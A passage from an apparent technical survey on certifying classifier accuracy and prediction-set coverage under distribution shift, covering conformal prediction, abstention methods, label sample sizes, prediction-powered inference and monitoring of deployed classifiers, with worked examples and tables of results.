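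For a new day photograph, the total is 10, so the weight has to reach 8. The first eight scores give 6.875 and all nine give 9.375, so the threshold is 0.90. The list now includes every label with a probability of at least 10%. For a new night photograph, the weight has to reach 9.5. All nine scores together give less than that, so the method returns every label. Two night photographs are too little evidence for a shorter list.

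Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead. If the share of infected patients rises from 10% to 30%, infected patients get the weight 3 and healthy ones 0.78. A new patient's class is unknown, so the method uses the weight 3 for that patient when it tests whether to list "infected" and 0.78 when it tests "healthy". Developers usually have to estimate the new class shares from the classifier's outputs, so errors in those estimates affect the coverage. Calibrating each class separately makes these weights unnecessary but requires more labels.

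A developer who knows only the size of the shift can calibrate the lists for higher coverage than needed. The total variation bound applies to coverage as well as accuracy, so lists calibrated for 95% coverage still cover at least 90% after any shift of distance 0.05. In the road example, where the distance is 0.4, the same calibration guarantees only 55%, and guaranteeing 60% would require listing every label.

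The developer can also assume limits on how the scores will change. If every score may rise by up to 0.1, adding 0.1 to the threshold preserves the coverage. If 5% of the examples may also change arbitrarily, the developer calibrates for 5 percentage points more coverage as well. Both limits are assumptions about future data, like the radius of a robustness certificate.

### Calibrating on the classifier's own labels

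If only unlabelled target inputs are available, the classifier's own predictions can take the place of the missing labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, analyse this approach, called pseudo-calibration. They assume that the class frequencies stay the same and that the inputs within each class move only a limited distance. With enough calibration inputs for a finite threshold, they prove that

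coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − R − L·ρ.

Here R is the average margin loss under P, and the loss on an input is 0 once the correct class leads by 1. L limits how fast that lead can change with the input, and ρ is the average Wasserstein distance between old and new inputs of the same class. With α at 20%, R at 8% and L·ρ at 10%, the guaranteed coverage is 62%.

This is an indirect way to certify accuracy. A label's score is its best rival's lead over it, so no label scores better than the predicted one, and the threshold is too low to admit any other label except in a tie. Apart from ties, then, each list contains only the predicted label or is empty, so coverage can't exceed accuracy. Under the same assumptions, the margin bound for the classifier itself guarantees an accuracy of 1 − R − L·ρ, which is 82% in this example.

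Siahkali and colleagues raise the threshold by keeping the predicted label where the classifier is confident and substituting a random label where it is not. They use labelled source data to decide how uncertain a prediction must be before they replace it. Coverage is never lower than with plain pseudo-calibration, but the method does not guarantee the chosen coverage level.

They tested the methods on images with an altered appearance and added noise, aiming for 80% coverage. Each cell of the table gives the coverage in percent and the average number of labels per list, over five runs. The last column shows what calibration with correct target labels would achieve.

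| Data and noise level | Source labels | Classifier's own labels | Own and random labels | Correct target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72.1 / 0.73 | 78.4 / 0.80 | 90.1 / 0.97 | 79.8 / 0.81 |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9 / 0.41 | 33.4 / 0.80 | 52.5 / 2.27 | 80.3 / 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5 / 0.86 | 49.5 / 0.80 | 90.9 / 3.84 | 79.8 / 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0 / 0.83 | 29.1 / 0.79 | 78.4 / 4.84 | 80.0 / 5.06 |
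| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4 / 4.52 | 42.0 / 0.80 | 93.1 / 15.23 | 79.6 / 5.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56.0 / 5.01 | 26.4 / 0.81 | 86.1 / 24.56 | 79.7 / 17.05 |

With the classifier's own labels, the average list length stays at about 0.80 while coverage falls from 78% to 26%. Siahkali and colleagues prove that this length is the same under any shift, so an operator who watched only list length would miss the drop in coverage.

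Adding random labels helps in every row, but coverage may still be far above or far below the target. The lists are almost three times as long as necessary on CIFAR-100 with little noise, and they omit the correct label nearly half the time on the noisiest digits. A developer without target labels can't tell which case applies. A competing method, WQLCP, covered 96.9% of those digits by listing an average of 8.9 of the ten possible labels.

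### Auditing the old classifier

Zhou and colleagues start from a small labelled sample of the target population. Their example is fraud detection, where criminals keep changing their tactics and new labels arrive slowly. They leave the old classifier unchanged and use half of the sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the classifier is right on a given input. They use the other half for calibration.

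With two classes, the audit model's output gives new class probabilities. If the classifier labels a payment legitimate with 99% confidence, but the audit model gives that label only a 60% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 60% for "legitimate" and 40% for "fraud". Split conformal prediction then builds the list from these probabilities. Because the calibration examples come from Q, the average coverage holds after any shift, even a concept shift, as long as Q does not change again.

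A second version aims to protect the inputs on which the classifier is unreliable. It groups inputs by the audit model's output and guarantees the chosen coverage in each group. The audit model will put some inputs in the wrong group. If a share m of all inputs is in the wrong group, and the truly unreliable inputs make up a share g, coverage among the latter is at least

1 − α − (1 + α)·m/g.

When α is 10%, m is 2% and g is 20%, this is 79%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups, where a few misplaced inputs matter most. Zhou and colleagues report that their method covers difficult inputs substantially better than existing methods, with a trade-off in the length of the lists. The labels it requires could also certify the old classifier's accuracy directly, but the audit adds information about which of the classifier's answers to doubt.

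### Refusing to answer

A classifier that abstains gives either one label or none. Gogulapati tested this on CIFAR-10 images, with no change in the data. His network classifies 92.92% of the test images correctly, so it could not validly be certified as 95% accurate when it answers every time. He let it abstain when its class probabilities were spread too evenly, and used 1,000 labelled images to certify an error rate of at most 5% among its answers. It then answered 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong.

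This refusal rule depends on the classifier's confidence. If a new camera makes the classifier confidently wrong, the rule lets the mistakes through. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, therefore use unlabelled target inputs to decide what to refuse. In their setting, PQ learning, an algorithm receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It has to return a classifier and a refusal rule such that, with high probability,

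(share of P refused) + (share of Q answered wrongly) ≤ ε.

The guarantee must hold for every pair P and Q. It sets no fixed limit on refusals under Q, because if Q contains only unfamiliar inputs, refusing them all may be the only safe option.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on the labelled data. It then searches the permitted classifiers for one that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on as many target inputs as possible. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the target inputs, Rejectron abstains on every input where they disagree and searches again among the rest. Each round removes more than a share ε of the target inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

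The correct rule is one of the candidates because it also agrees with h on the training data. If h still gave wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, the search would find the correct rule or one that disagrees even more, and Rejectron would continue. The critic in DIS² runs nearly the same search, but uses the disagreement to raise an error bound rather than to refuse inputs.

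Suppose a courier's training data contain light parcels of up to 0.49 kg and heavy ones from 0.52 kg, and the classifier h labels a parcel heavy if it weighs at least 0.52 kg. At a new depot, 40% of the parcels weigh 0.51 kg. h labels these light, but a rule with its threshold just above 0.49 kg fits the same training data and labels them heavy. Rejectron abstains on all parcels between the two thresholds. If weights in the original population were spread evenly from 0 to 1 kg, it would abstain on about 3% of those parcels, compared with 40% at the new depot.

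For future inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of P refused is at most ε* and the share of Q answered wrongly is at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

The VC dimension d measures how flexible the class of rules is, and it is 1 for single thresholds. With 10,000 examples from each population and δ at 5%, the bounds are then 9.4% for refusals and 18.7% for errors. With a million examples, they fall to 1.1% and 2.2%. But for flat boundaries in a thousand dimensions, d is about 1,000, and the bound on errors is 68% of Q even with a million examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, halving ε requires roughly four times as many labelled examples.

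The share of inputs refused under Q is at most the share refused under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. With a distance of 40%, a road classifier that refuses 1% of the developers' photographs could refuse up to 41% at the customer's site. A second bound is much tighter in this example. If no kind of input is more than Λ times as common under Q as under P, the share refused grows by at most a factor of Λ. Night photographs are five times as common at the customer's site, so the classifier refuses at most 5% there.

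In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on eight lower-case letters and made two test sets. Half of the first set were capitals, and half of the second were nearly identical copies of a few letters that the classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from source data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.81% on the set with capitals but 76.78% on the set with copies. Each copy looks ordinary, and only their number is suspicious. A simple version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which refuses inputs that a second classifier recognises as coming from the new data, kept errors low on both sets while refusing few source letters.

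### Answers that must be right

In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) seek a guarantee for each answer. Their learner considers every rule in the class that fits all the training labels. It answers when all these rules give the same label and refuses otherwise. Its answer must be correct if the true rule is one of them. No learner with the same information can guarantee more, because any refused input has two possible labels that both fit the data.

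The guarantee requires no comparison between P and Q and holds even if they have no inputs in common. The shift affects only how often the learner answers. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough training data, the expected answer rate under Q is at least

1 − Θ·ε − δ.

The required number of examples grows with 1/ε². Θ measures how much of Q is in dispute among rules that nearly agree on P. If the true threshold for the parcels is 0.5 kg and the old weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 kg, rules that differ from the truth on at most 1% of the old parcels have thresholds between 0.49 and 0.51 kg. If the new weights are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 kg, 5% of the new parcels lie in that interval, so Θ is 5%/1% = 5. With ε at 1%, the learner answers at least 95% − δ of the new parcels. If all the new parcels weighed between 0.49 and 0.51 kg, Θ would be 100 and the learner might answer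 none.

Both approaches assume that the same rule gives the correct label before and after the shift, and that this rule belongs to a class known in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with illegal images. Under American law, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself, so the rule stays the same until the law changes.

The second condition is harder to meet with neural networks. A class flexible enough to contain the true rule for photographs usually makes the classical error bound vacuous, and the same flexibility would make the learner abstain on nearly every input. Balcan and colleagues leave efficient methods for neural networks as an open problem.

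The basic guarantees also require correct training labels. Balcan and colleagues can relax this requirement by having the classifier answer only when all rules with a training error below a set tolerance agree, which leads to more refusals. In PQ learning, if the best rule is wrong on a share η of each population, no algorithm can guarantee that the refusal rate on P and the error rate on Q will both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

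### Certified refusals under changed data

*Available Guardrails* tests how a certified refusal rule performs when the data change. The classifiers sort requests to an automated assistant by what the user wants, and the target is for at least 90% of the answers to be right (90% precision). The researchers varied how many requests were out of scope, meaning that they fit none of the assistant's tasks. They used five trained models and repeated each test 30 times.

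When out-of-scope requests made up 30% of the traffic, the old refusal rule's precision fell to 75.3%. The researchers then used the exact class frequencies to resample the calibration data to match the new mix, and chose a new rule. This restored precision to 93.5%, but the classifier answered only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the resampling weights, the system was more useful because it answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision of 86.7% missed the target, so its certificate was false.

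Resampling causes part of the loss in answers. In the study's evaluation data, 6.25% of requests were out of scope. To raise that share to 30%, a developer can keep every out-of-scope request but only about one in six of the others, which leaves about a fifth of the labels. The smaller sample makes the upper bound on the error looser, so the developer has to choose a stricter refusal rule.

Reweighting could not repair concept shift. The researchers simulated it by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the inputs as they were. Each input was still as common as before, so every weight was 1 and reweighting changed nothing. Only new labels could reveal the change. When 5% of these answers had become wrong, recalibrating with new labels gave a precision of 91.3% while answering 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the method refused every request in every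 repetition, because no confidence threshold can keep the error safely below 10% if a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong.

### Who gets no answer?

A system can meet any error limit by refusing almost everything. In *Available Guardrails*, a language model that chooses which software function to call is right 83% of the time. It could answer 79% of requests on average with a precision target of 80%, but only 17% with a target of 90%. A content-moderation classifier that is right 89% of the time could answer 97% with the 90% target. So abstention is most useful when the classifier's accuracy is already close to the target, or when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well.

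A classifier can have an acceptable overall answer rate and still answer almost nothing in one group. If the road classifier refused every night photograph, it would answer half of the customer's photographs and be right on 98% of those it answered. That may suit a customer who can assign a person to the night shift, but it is useless to one who bought the system for driving at night. In another dataset, the requests to an assistant fell into 18 scenarios. When the researchers certified small groups of requests separately, without mixing scenarios, fewer than six scenarios on average had any certified group.

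Goldwasser and colleagues warn that their own method, PQ learning, can treat people unequally when it abstains. They cite commercial systems that classify gender from photographs of faces and are highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training data contained mostly light-skinned faces. Refusing to classify dark-skinned people would avoid wrong labels but still treat them unequally, and it could give developers an excuse not to collect better data. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend a more diverse training sample or, sometimes, no machine learning at all.

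One advantage of abstention over always answering is that an operator can count refusals without knowing the correct labels, and can count them separately for each group whose members are identifiable. The operator can discover the road classifier's wrong answers at night only by checking them against the correct labels, but would notice a 100% refusal rate on the first night.

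## How many labels from the new setting are enough?

The exact binomial method, which certified the road classifier's accuracy on the developers' data, works just as well on the customer's data. If someone labels a random sample from the target distribution Q, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the floor is valid under any kind of shift, including concept shift and the appearance of new classes. The method requires only that every input has the same chance of selection, that the labels are correct, and that nobody has used them to choose the classifier.

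If the customer labels 100 random photographs from the site and the classifier gets 84 right, the method certifies with 95% confidence that its accuracy there is at least about 77%. The developers' 1,000 labels gave a floor of 78% at this site, but that floor holds only if nothing except the mix of day and night has changed. With 1,000 labels from the site and 840 right answers, the customer's floor rises to about 82%, two points below the true accuracy.

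### Sample sizes for a target accuracy

A classifier with accuracy a gets n random inputs all right with probability aⁿ. An error-free test therefore certifies an accuracy of at least a with 95% confidence once aⁿ is at most 0.05. For 99% accuracy this takes 299 cases, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. The table gives the number of labelled cases needed for several accuracy targets and error counts.

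| Errors in the sample | 95% accuracy | 99% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy | One error in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 16,959 | 17.0 million |

If the classifier makes no errors on the test, the number of labels needed is roughly three divided by the tolerated error rate. It does not depend on the number of classes or the size of the network.

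The smallest test is often a poor choice, because a good classifier can easily fail it. A classifier with 99.5% accuracy has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 cases right. If the developers plan for 1,693 cases and allow ten errors, the same classifier has about a 77% chance of passing, and a pass still certifies 99% accuracy.

The developers have to set the test plan in advance. Suppose they test 299 cases, find one error, and decide to continue to 473. A classifier with exactly 99% accuracy then has two chances to pass, and it passes with probability 7.6% instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that probability.

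### Stopping early

Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets developers check the result after every label. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues used it in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) to test classifiers that predict whether a machine, such as a cruise controller, can reach an unsafe state within a given time. They wanted to certify an accuracy of at least 99.7%. No test can reliably separate 99.7% from a value just below it, so they compared 99.8% with 99.6% and accepted a 1% chance of error in each direction.

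The test keeps a running ratio of how probable the results are under the two accuracies. A right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.998/0.996, or about 1.002, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.002/0.004, which halves it. With Wald's usual limits, the classifier passes when the ratio reaches 99 and fails when it falls to 1/99. An error-free classifier passes after 2,291 cases. Offsetting each error takes about 346 right answers, and seven errors at the start are enough to fail.

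Phan and colleagues ran 48 such tests on six types of classifier and four systems, half for accuracy and half for the rate of missed dangers. Only three tests needed more than 10,000 labels, and the longest took 28,500. One type of deep network passed every test, and its accuracy tests took between 2,300 and 5,800 labels. A test of fixed size with the same error limits would need roughly 16,000. A pass shows with 99% confidence only that accuracy is above 99.6%, not 99.7%.

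These labels were cheap because they came from a simulator or a model checker, a program that analyses a system's possible behaviour. Stopping early saves more money when people do the labelling, especially if the classifier is bad. Suppose the customer tests the road classifier and accepts a 5% chance of failing it if its accuracy is 95%, and a 5% chance of passing it if its accuracy is 90%. Its true accuracy at the site is 84%, so a test that can stop early fails it after about 50 labels on average. A test of fixed size would need about 300.

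### A guarantee for every class

A classifier can be 99% accurate overall and still get every example of a rare class wrong. Similarly, prediction sets can have high average coverage but almost always omit the correct label for examples from one class. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* how many target labels are needed to guarantee coverage in each class without making the sets needlessly large.

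They prove that without target labels and without limits on the shift, no method can do this for every target population. Suppose 20% of the photographs at a new site are blurred, and either all of the blurred ones show bicycles or none do. In both cases, sharp photographs of bicycles make up another 5% of the total. The unlabelled photographs are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these and the source data must produce the same lists.

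In the first world, 80% of the bicycles are in blurred photographs. To cover 90% of all bicycles, the method has to list "bicycle" for at least 87.5% of the blurred photographs, even if it covers every bicycle in a sharp photograph. In the second world, all these entries are unnecessary and add an average of 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175 labels per list. Assumptions such as covariate shift or label shift can remove the ambiguity, as they do for accuracy.

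With target labels, Han and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class:

1. Collect m labelled target examples of the class, compute the score of the correct label for each, and sort the scores.
2. Choose the accepted chance δ that any part of the guarantee fails, and divide it by 2K, where K is the number of classes.
3. Take as the threshold the score with the lowest rank k for which P(Bin(m, 1 − α) ≥ k) is at most δ/(2K). Here 1 − α is the desired coverage.
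4. If even the highest score does not meet this condition, make the threshold infinite, so that every list includes the class.

The highest score meets the condition if (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K). For 10 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the right side is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so

m ≥ ln(0.0025)/ln(0.9) = 56.9.

The developers need 57 labels per class, or 570 in total. For 100 classes they need 79 per class, or 7,900 in total.

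With 57 labels, the threshold is the highest of the 57 scores, and the average coverage is 57/58, or 98.3%. The lists are therefore longer than 90% coverage requires. To keep the coverage of all ten classes between 90% and 95%, the developers need roughly 900 labels per class. In general, the total grows in proportion to

K·log K/ε²,

where ε is the tolerated distance between each threshold and the lowest valid one. The factor K is there because each class needs its own threshold, and log K because all of them have to be right at once. Han and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate.

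Rare classes require more labelling if the labels come from a random stream of inputs. If bicycles make up 1% of the photographs, finding 57 bicycles takes about 5,700 labelled photographs. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, labelling 345 × 91 random examples left 59% of the thresholds infinite on average.

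### Good averages, bad classes

Han and colleagues also measured what happens to individual classes when the thresholds come from source data. The table compares using one threshold for all classes with using a separate threshold for each, with a target of 90% coverage. The arrows go from the single-threshold results to the separate-threshold results.

| Change in the data | Classes | Average coverage (%) | Coverage of the worst class (%) | Labels per list |
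|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, performed by other people | 60 | 88.1 → 88.1 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Human actions, recorded with another sensor | 5 | 50.1 → 49.4 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Small photographs with added noise | 100 | 83.8 → 82.4 | 38.7 → 66.9 | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1 → 97.4 | 19.2 → 86.4 | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2 → 94.5 | 45.6 → 61.7 | 4.88 → 13.93 |

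With clip art, average coverage was 98.1%, but for one class the lists contained the correct label only 19.2% of the time. Separate thresholds nearly fixed this but did not help with the new sensor. With sketches, they improved coverage for the worst class but lowered the average over the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%. The source thresholds alone were not enough to predict which outcome would occur.

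Calibrating with a few target labels can work less well than calibrating with many source labels. When other people performed the human actions, ordinary calibration with 19 target labels per class had 75.7% coverage on the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for separate source thresholds. Ordinary calibration overtook the source thresholds at about 42 target labels per class. The method with the simultaneous guarantee needed 74 labels per class to produce finite thresholds. Its lists were 4.4 times as long as those from ordinary calibration with 79 labels per class, and still more than twice as long with 149.

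### Choosing which inputs to label

Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by each group's share of the inputs. It saves labels if accuracy differs between groups. At the customer's site, labelling 1,000 photographs chosen at random gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 1.16 percentage points. Labelling 500 day and 500 night photographs instead reduces this to 1.07 points.

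Labeling more night photographs than day photographs works better here. The classifier is nearly always right on day photographs, so a few hundred labels are enough to confirm this, while its results on night photographs vary more. The best split of 1,000 labels is about 234 day and 766 night photographs, which gives a standard error of 0.95 points. Matching that precision with randomly chosen photographs would take about 1,500 labels.

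The customer has to guess where the errors are before choosing the split. The weighted estimate is still unbiased even if the guess is wrong, but a bad guess can make it less precise than an estimate from random sampling.

### A few true labels and many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a second model to judge the inputs that nobody has labelled. Suppose people label 500 random photographs from the customer's site and a larger, slower model labels another 20,000. According to the larger model, the road classifier is right on 88% of the 20,000. On the 500 photographs with both kinds of label, the classifier is right on 83% according to people and on 86% according to the larger model. The larger model is thus three points too generous, and the corrected estimate is

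88% + (83% − 86%) = 85%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

λ·(average machine verdict on the unlabelled inputs) + average of (human verdict − λ·machine verdict) on the labelled inputs.

A verdict is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ sets how much weight the machine verdicts get. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased, however biased the machine is. The same method can also correct estimates based on the classifier's confidence. Average confidence was off by 32 points in the radar tests, but we can measure that gap with a labelled sample from Q and remove it.

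The saving depends on how closely the machine labels follow the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by about R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between the predictions and the true values. A correlation of 0.8 saves about 64% of the labels, while one of 0.2 saves only about 4%. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) expresses the saving as an effective sample size, which is the number of human labels multiplied by the ratio of the variance without machine labels to the variance with them. If machine labels halve the variance, 500 human labels count as 1,000.

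Machine labels help little when they correlate weakly with human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a language model's preferences between pairs of items correlated weakly with people's, and standard prediction-powered inference improved the estimates only marginally. A version that focused on comparisons where the model tended to agree with people did clearly better.

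### What the method adds to classifier evaluation

Zou and colleagues extended the method to measures that earlier versions could not easily handle, including the true positive rate (the share of positives a test finds), the false positive rate, and the area under the curve. They tried it on Portuguese wines, using density to tell red from white. They treated about a fifth to a third of the wines as labelled and used a second model to predict the colour of all of them from their chemical properties.

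| Measure | Standard error with labels only | With machine labels added | With every wine labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (points) | 2.60 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| False positive rate (points) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Area under the curve | 0.0153 | 0.0082 | 0.0069 |

Halving the standard error has the same effect as collecting about four times as many labels. But the second model was almost perfect, with an area under the curve of 0.996. A developer who had such a model for a difficult task would probably deploy it instead of the classifier under test.

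Zou and colleagues show that a second model isn't always necessary. For the three measures in the table, the classifier's own probabilities can serve as the machine labels. This doesn't work for the mean squared error, because a model compared with its own predictions always has an error of zero. Plain accuracy has the same problem if the machine labels are the classifier's chosen labels, since the two match on every input. The classifier's confidence can still help if it tends to be lower on the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

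The confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation, so they are exact only in the limit of large samples. In Zou and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 labels, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the approximation is less accurate with few labels and suggests bootstrap methods as an alternative. A developer whose classifier makes no errors on 59 labeled examples should use the exact binomial method.

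Training the second model on the same labels that later correct it can also invalidate the certificate. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation with 200 labels in which intervals built this way contained the true value 87.1% of the time instead of 95%. Cross-fitting, which trains on some of the labels and corrects with the others, raised this to 94.0%. It made the intervals 32% longer, but they were still less than half as long as those from the labels alone. When a poor second model was given full weight, the intervals were slightly longer than without machine labels.

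### Testing by operational profile

Reliability engineers make tests resemble real use by following an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, apply this idea by dividing the input space into small cells. They estimate the classifier's error rate in each cell, weight each rate by how often inputs fall in that cell under the profile, and add up the results. The total is the probability of misclassification per input, which they report with a confidence level.

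With only two cells, day and night, this calculation gave 84% accuracy at the customer's site. If the mix changes again, the customer can keep the cell results and replace the profile. This saves labels but again assumes that inputs within a cell, and their correct labels, stay the same. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of features. Dividing each of ten features into ten intervals gives ten billion cells. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated their tool on simplified case studies.

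Phan and colleagues estimated a profile by simulating which states each machine would visit. For the cruise controller, accuracy was 99.95% for a network tested on evenly spread states and 99.14% for one tested on the simulated states. For a car's powertrain, the figures were 96.68% and 100%. The networks were also trained on different data, so the profile may not explain the whole difference.

### Very rare failures

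Most developers cannot obtain three million error-free cases. At ten seconds per case, labelling them would take about 8,300 hours, or four years for one full-time employee. Certifying an error rate of one in a billion would take four thousand years of labelling. The same arithmetic applies to road tests. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company has to drive it about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

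Stratified sampling does little to reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the developers believe that errors occur only in fog, which makes up 1% of the inputs. They can concentrate their tests on fog, but a certificate for one error in a million also has to cover the other 99%. Unless they have some other proof that errors there are rarer than one in a million, they need another three million labeled cases to show it.

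If two classifiers each err once in a thousand cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in a million. Showing that each errs this rarely takes only about 3,000 error-free cases, far fewer than testing the one-in-a-million rate directly would take, but those cases provide almost no evidence about whether the errors are independent. In the earlier example, two radar detectors are each wrong on 30% of echoes and both wrong on 25%, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) cites work by Zhao, Strigini and colleagues on systems with two channels, one of them nearly perfect, and on judging autonomous vehicles from road tests.

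### Wrong and late labels

The binomial method counts disagreements between the classifier and the labels. If a share r of the labels is wrong, the true accuracy can be up to r lower than the rate of agreement. For example, if the certified agreement is 99% and at most 2% of the labels are wrong, the guaranteed accuracy is only 97%. Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't remove this gap.

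Mistakes in the labels often make the classifier look worse than it is. With two classes, if the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs and the labels are independently wrong on 2%, the measured error rate is about 3%. Mistakes are more dangerous when labellers see the classifier's answer first and tend to accept it, because the test then counts shared mistakes as correct answers. Hiding the classifier's answer from labellers avoids this particular problem. A developer can also have experts recheck a random sample of the labels and use prediction-powered inference, with the ordinary labels in place of the machine labels.

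When a classifier's error rate is very low, most of its apparent errors are wrong labels. If people mislabel one case in a thousand, a test of three million cases contains about 3,000 wrong labels, and someone has to check every disagreement between the classifier and the labels before the developers can claim an error-free run.

Some labels arrive late. A lender learns whether a borrower defaults only months after the classifier's prediction, and early defaults become known before successful repayments. Suppose labels have arrived for 700 of 1,000 randomly chosen loans, and the classifier was wrong on 14 of them. The error rate among the labeled loans is 2%, but the rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%, depending on the missing 300 labels. A developer who cannot wait has to count the missing cases as errors or make an assumption about them.

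Zou and colleagues give a method for one such assumption. In their example, patients in high-income areas are more likely to have a diagnosis on record because they can attend appointments more easily. If 60% of patients in high-income areas and 20% of those in low-income areas have labels, the labelled patients get weights of 1/0.6 and 1/0.2 respectively. The weighted sample then represents all patients, provided that within each area the chance of having a label does not depend on the diagnosis. The method fails if sicker patients in the same area see a doctor more often.

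## How long does a certificate stay valid after deployment?

With 1,000 labelled photographs from the site, the customer could certify an accuracy of at least about 82%. Suppose the customer took the sample in June, when half of the photographs showed night scenes. As the nights grow longer, accuracy falls below the certified minimum once night scenes make up more than about 57% of the photographs, and the June labels can't show whether this has happened by December.

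A certificate therefore has no fixed lifetime. The customer can assume a limit on how far the data will change, or keep checking.

### False alarms from repeated checks

Suppose the customer labels a fresh batch every week and runs a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

If each check uses all the labels collected so far, successive checks share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. But if the checks continue indefinitely at the same 5% level, a false alarm becomes practically certain.

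A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each check, that all hold at once with a stated probability. A simple way to build one is to give check number k a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the accepted failure chance. The first check gets a half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The shares never add up to more than 1, so the total chance of failure stays within the accepted level however often the customer checks and whenever they stop.

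Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use confidence sequences to monitor classifiers. They want an alarm only if the error has risen by more than a tolerance ε. Let U be an upper bound on the error under the source distribution P, computed once from test data, and let Lₜ be the lower bound on the current error after t new labels. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as

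Lₜ > U + ε.

If U and the confidence sequence each have a 5% failure chance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

Some of the tightest confidence sequences come from an argument about betting. The road classifier's certified error on P is at most 6.3%. With a tolerance of 3.7 points, the alarm line is an error of 10%. Imagine a gambler who starts with one euro and bets that the error is above this line. Each wrong label multiplies the money by 1.6, and each right one multiplies it by 0.933. If the error is exactly 10%, the average factor is

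0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.933 = 1,

so the bet is fair, and if the error is lower, the gambler loses on average. In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning one euro into 20 is at most 1 in 20. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm when the money reaches 20 euros. Running such a bet against every possible error rate gives the confidence sequence, whose lower bound is the smallest rate against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 euros.

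At the customer's site the error is 16%, and this bet reaches 20 euros after about 190 labels on average. If the error were 12%, the same bet would usually lose money, because its factors suit an error of 16%. Practical methods adjust the stakes to the results so far. But even with the best factors for 12%, the gambler would need about 1,400 labels on average to reach 20 euros.

### Late labels and slow alarms

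Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also works if only some predictions get labels, or if labels arrive late and in batches. Late labels do not cause extra false alarms as long as the labelled cases remain representative, but they delay every true alarm. If a lender learns about defaults six months after each loan, an alarm comes at least six months after the change.

A long period of good performance can also delay the alarm, because the bound applies to the average error since monitoring began. Suppose the error is 5% for the first 2,000 labels and then jumps to 16%. The average passes 10% only after another 1,667 labels. The customer can start a new test every month to avoid this, but has to divide the failure chance among the tests.

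Small changes can go unnoticed for a long time. In its simulation of concept shift, *Available Guardrails* also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints, with a correction for the number of tests. When 2.5% of the classifier's confident correct answers had become wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases. If each probe is one labelled request, 2,000 probes correspond to about 40,000 requests.

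### The Detectron

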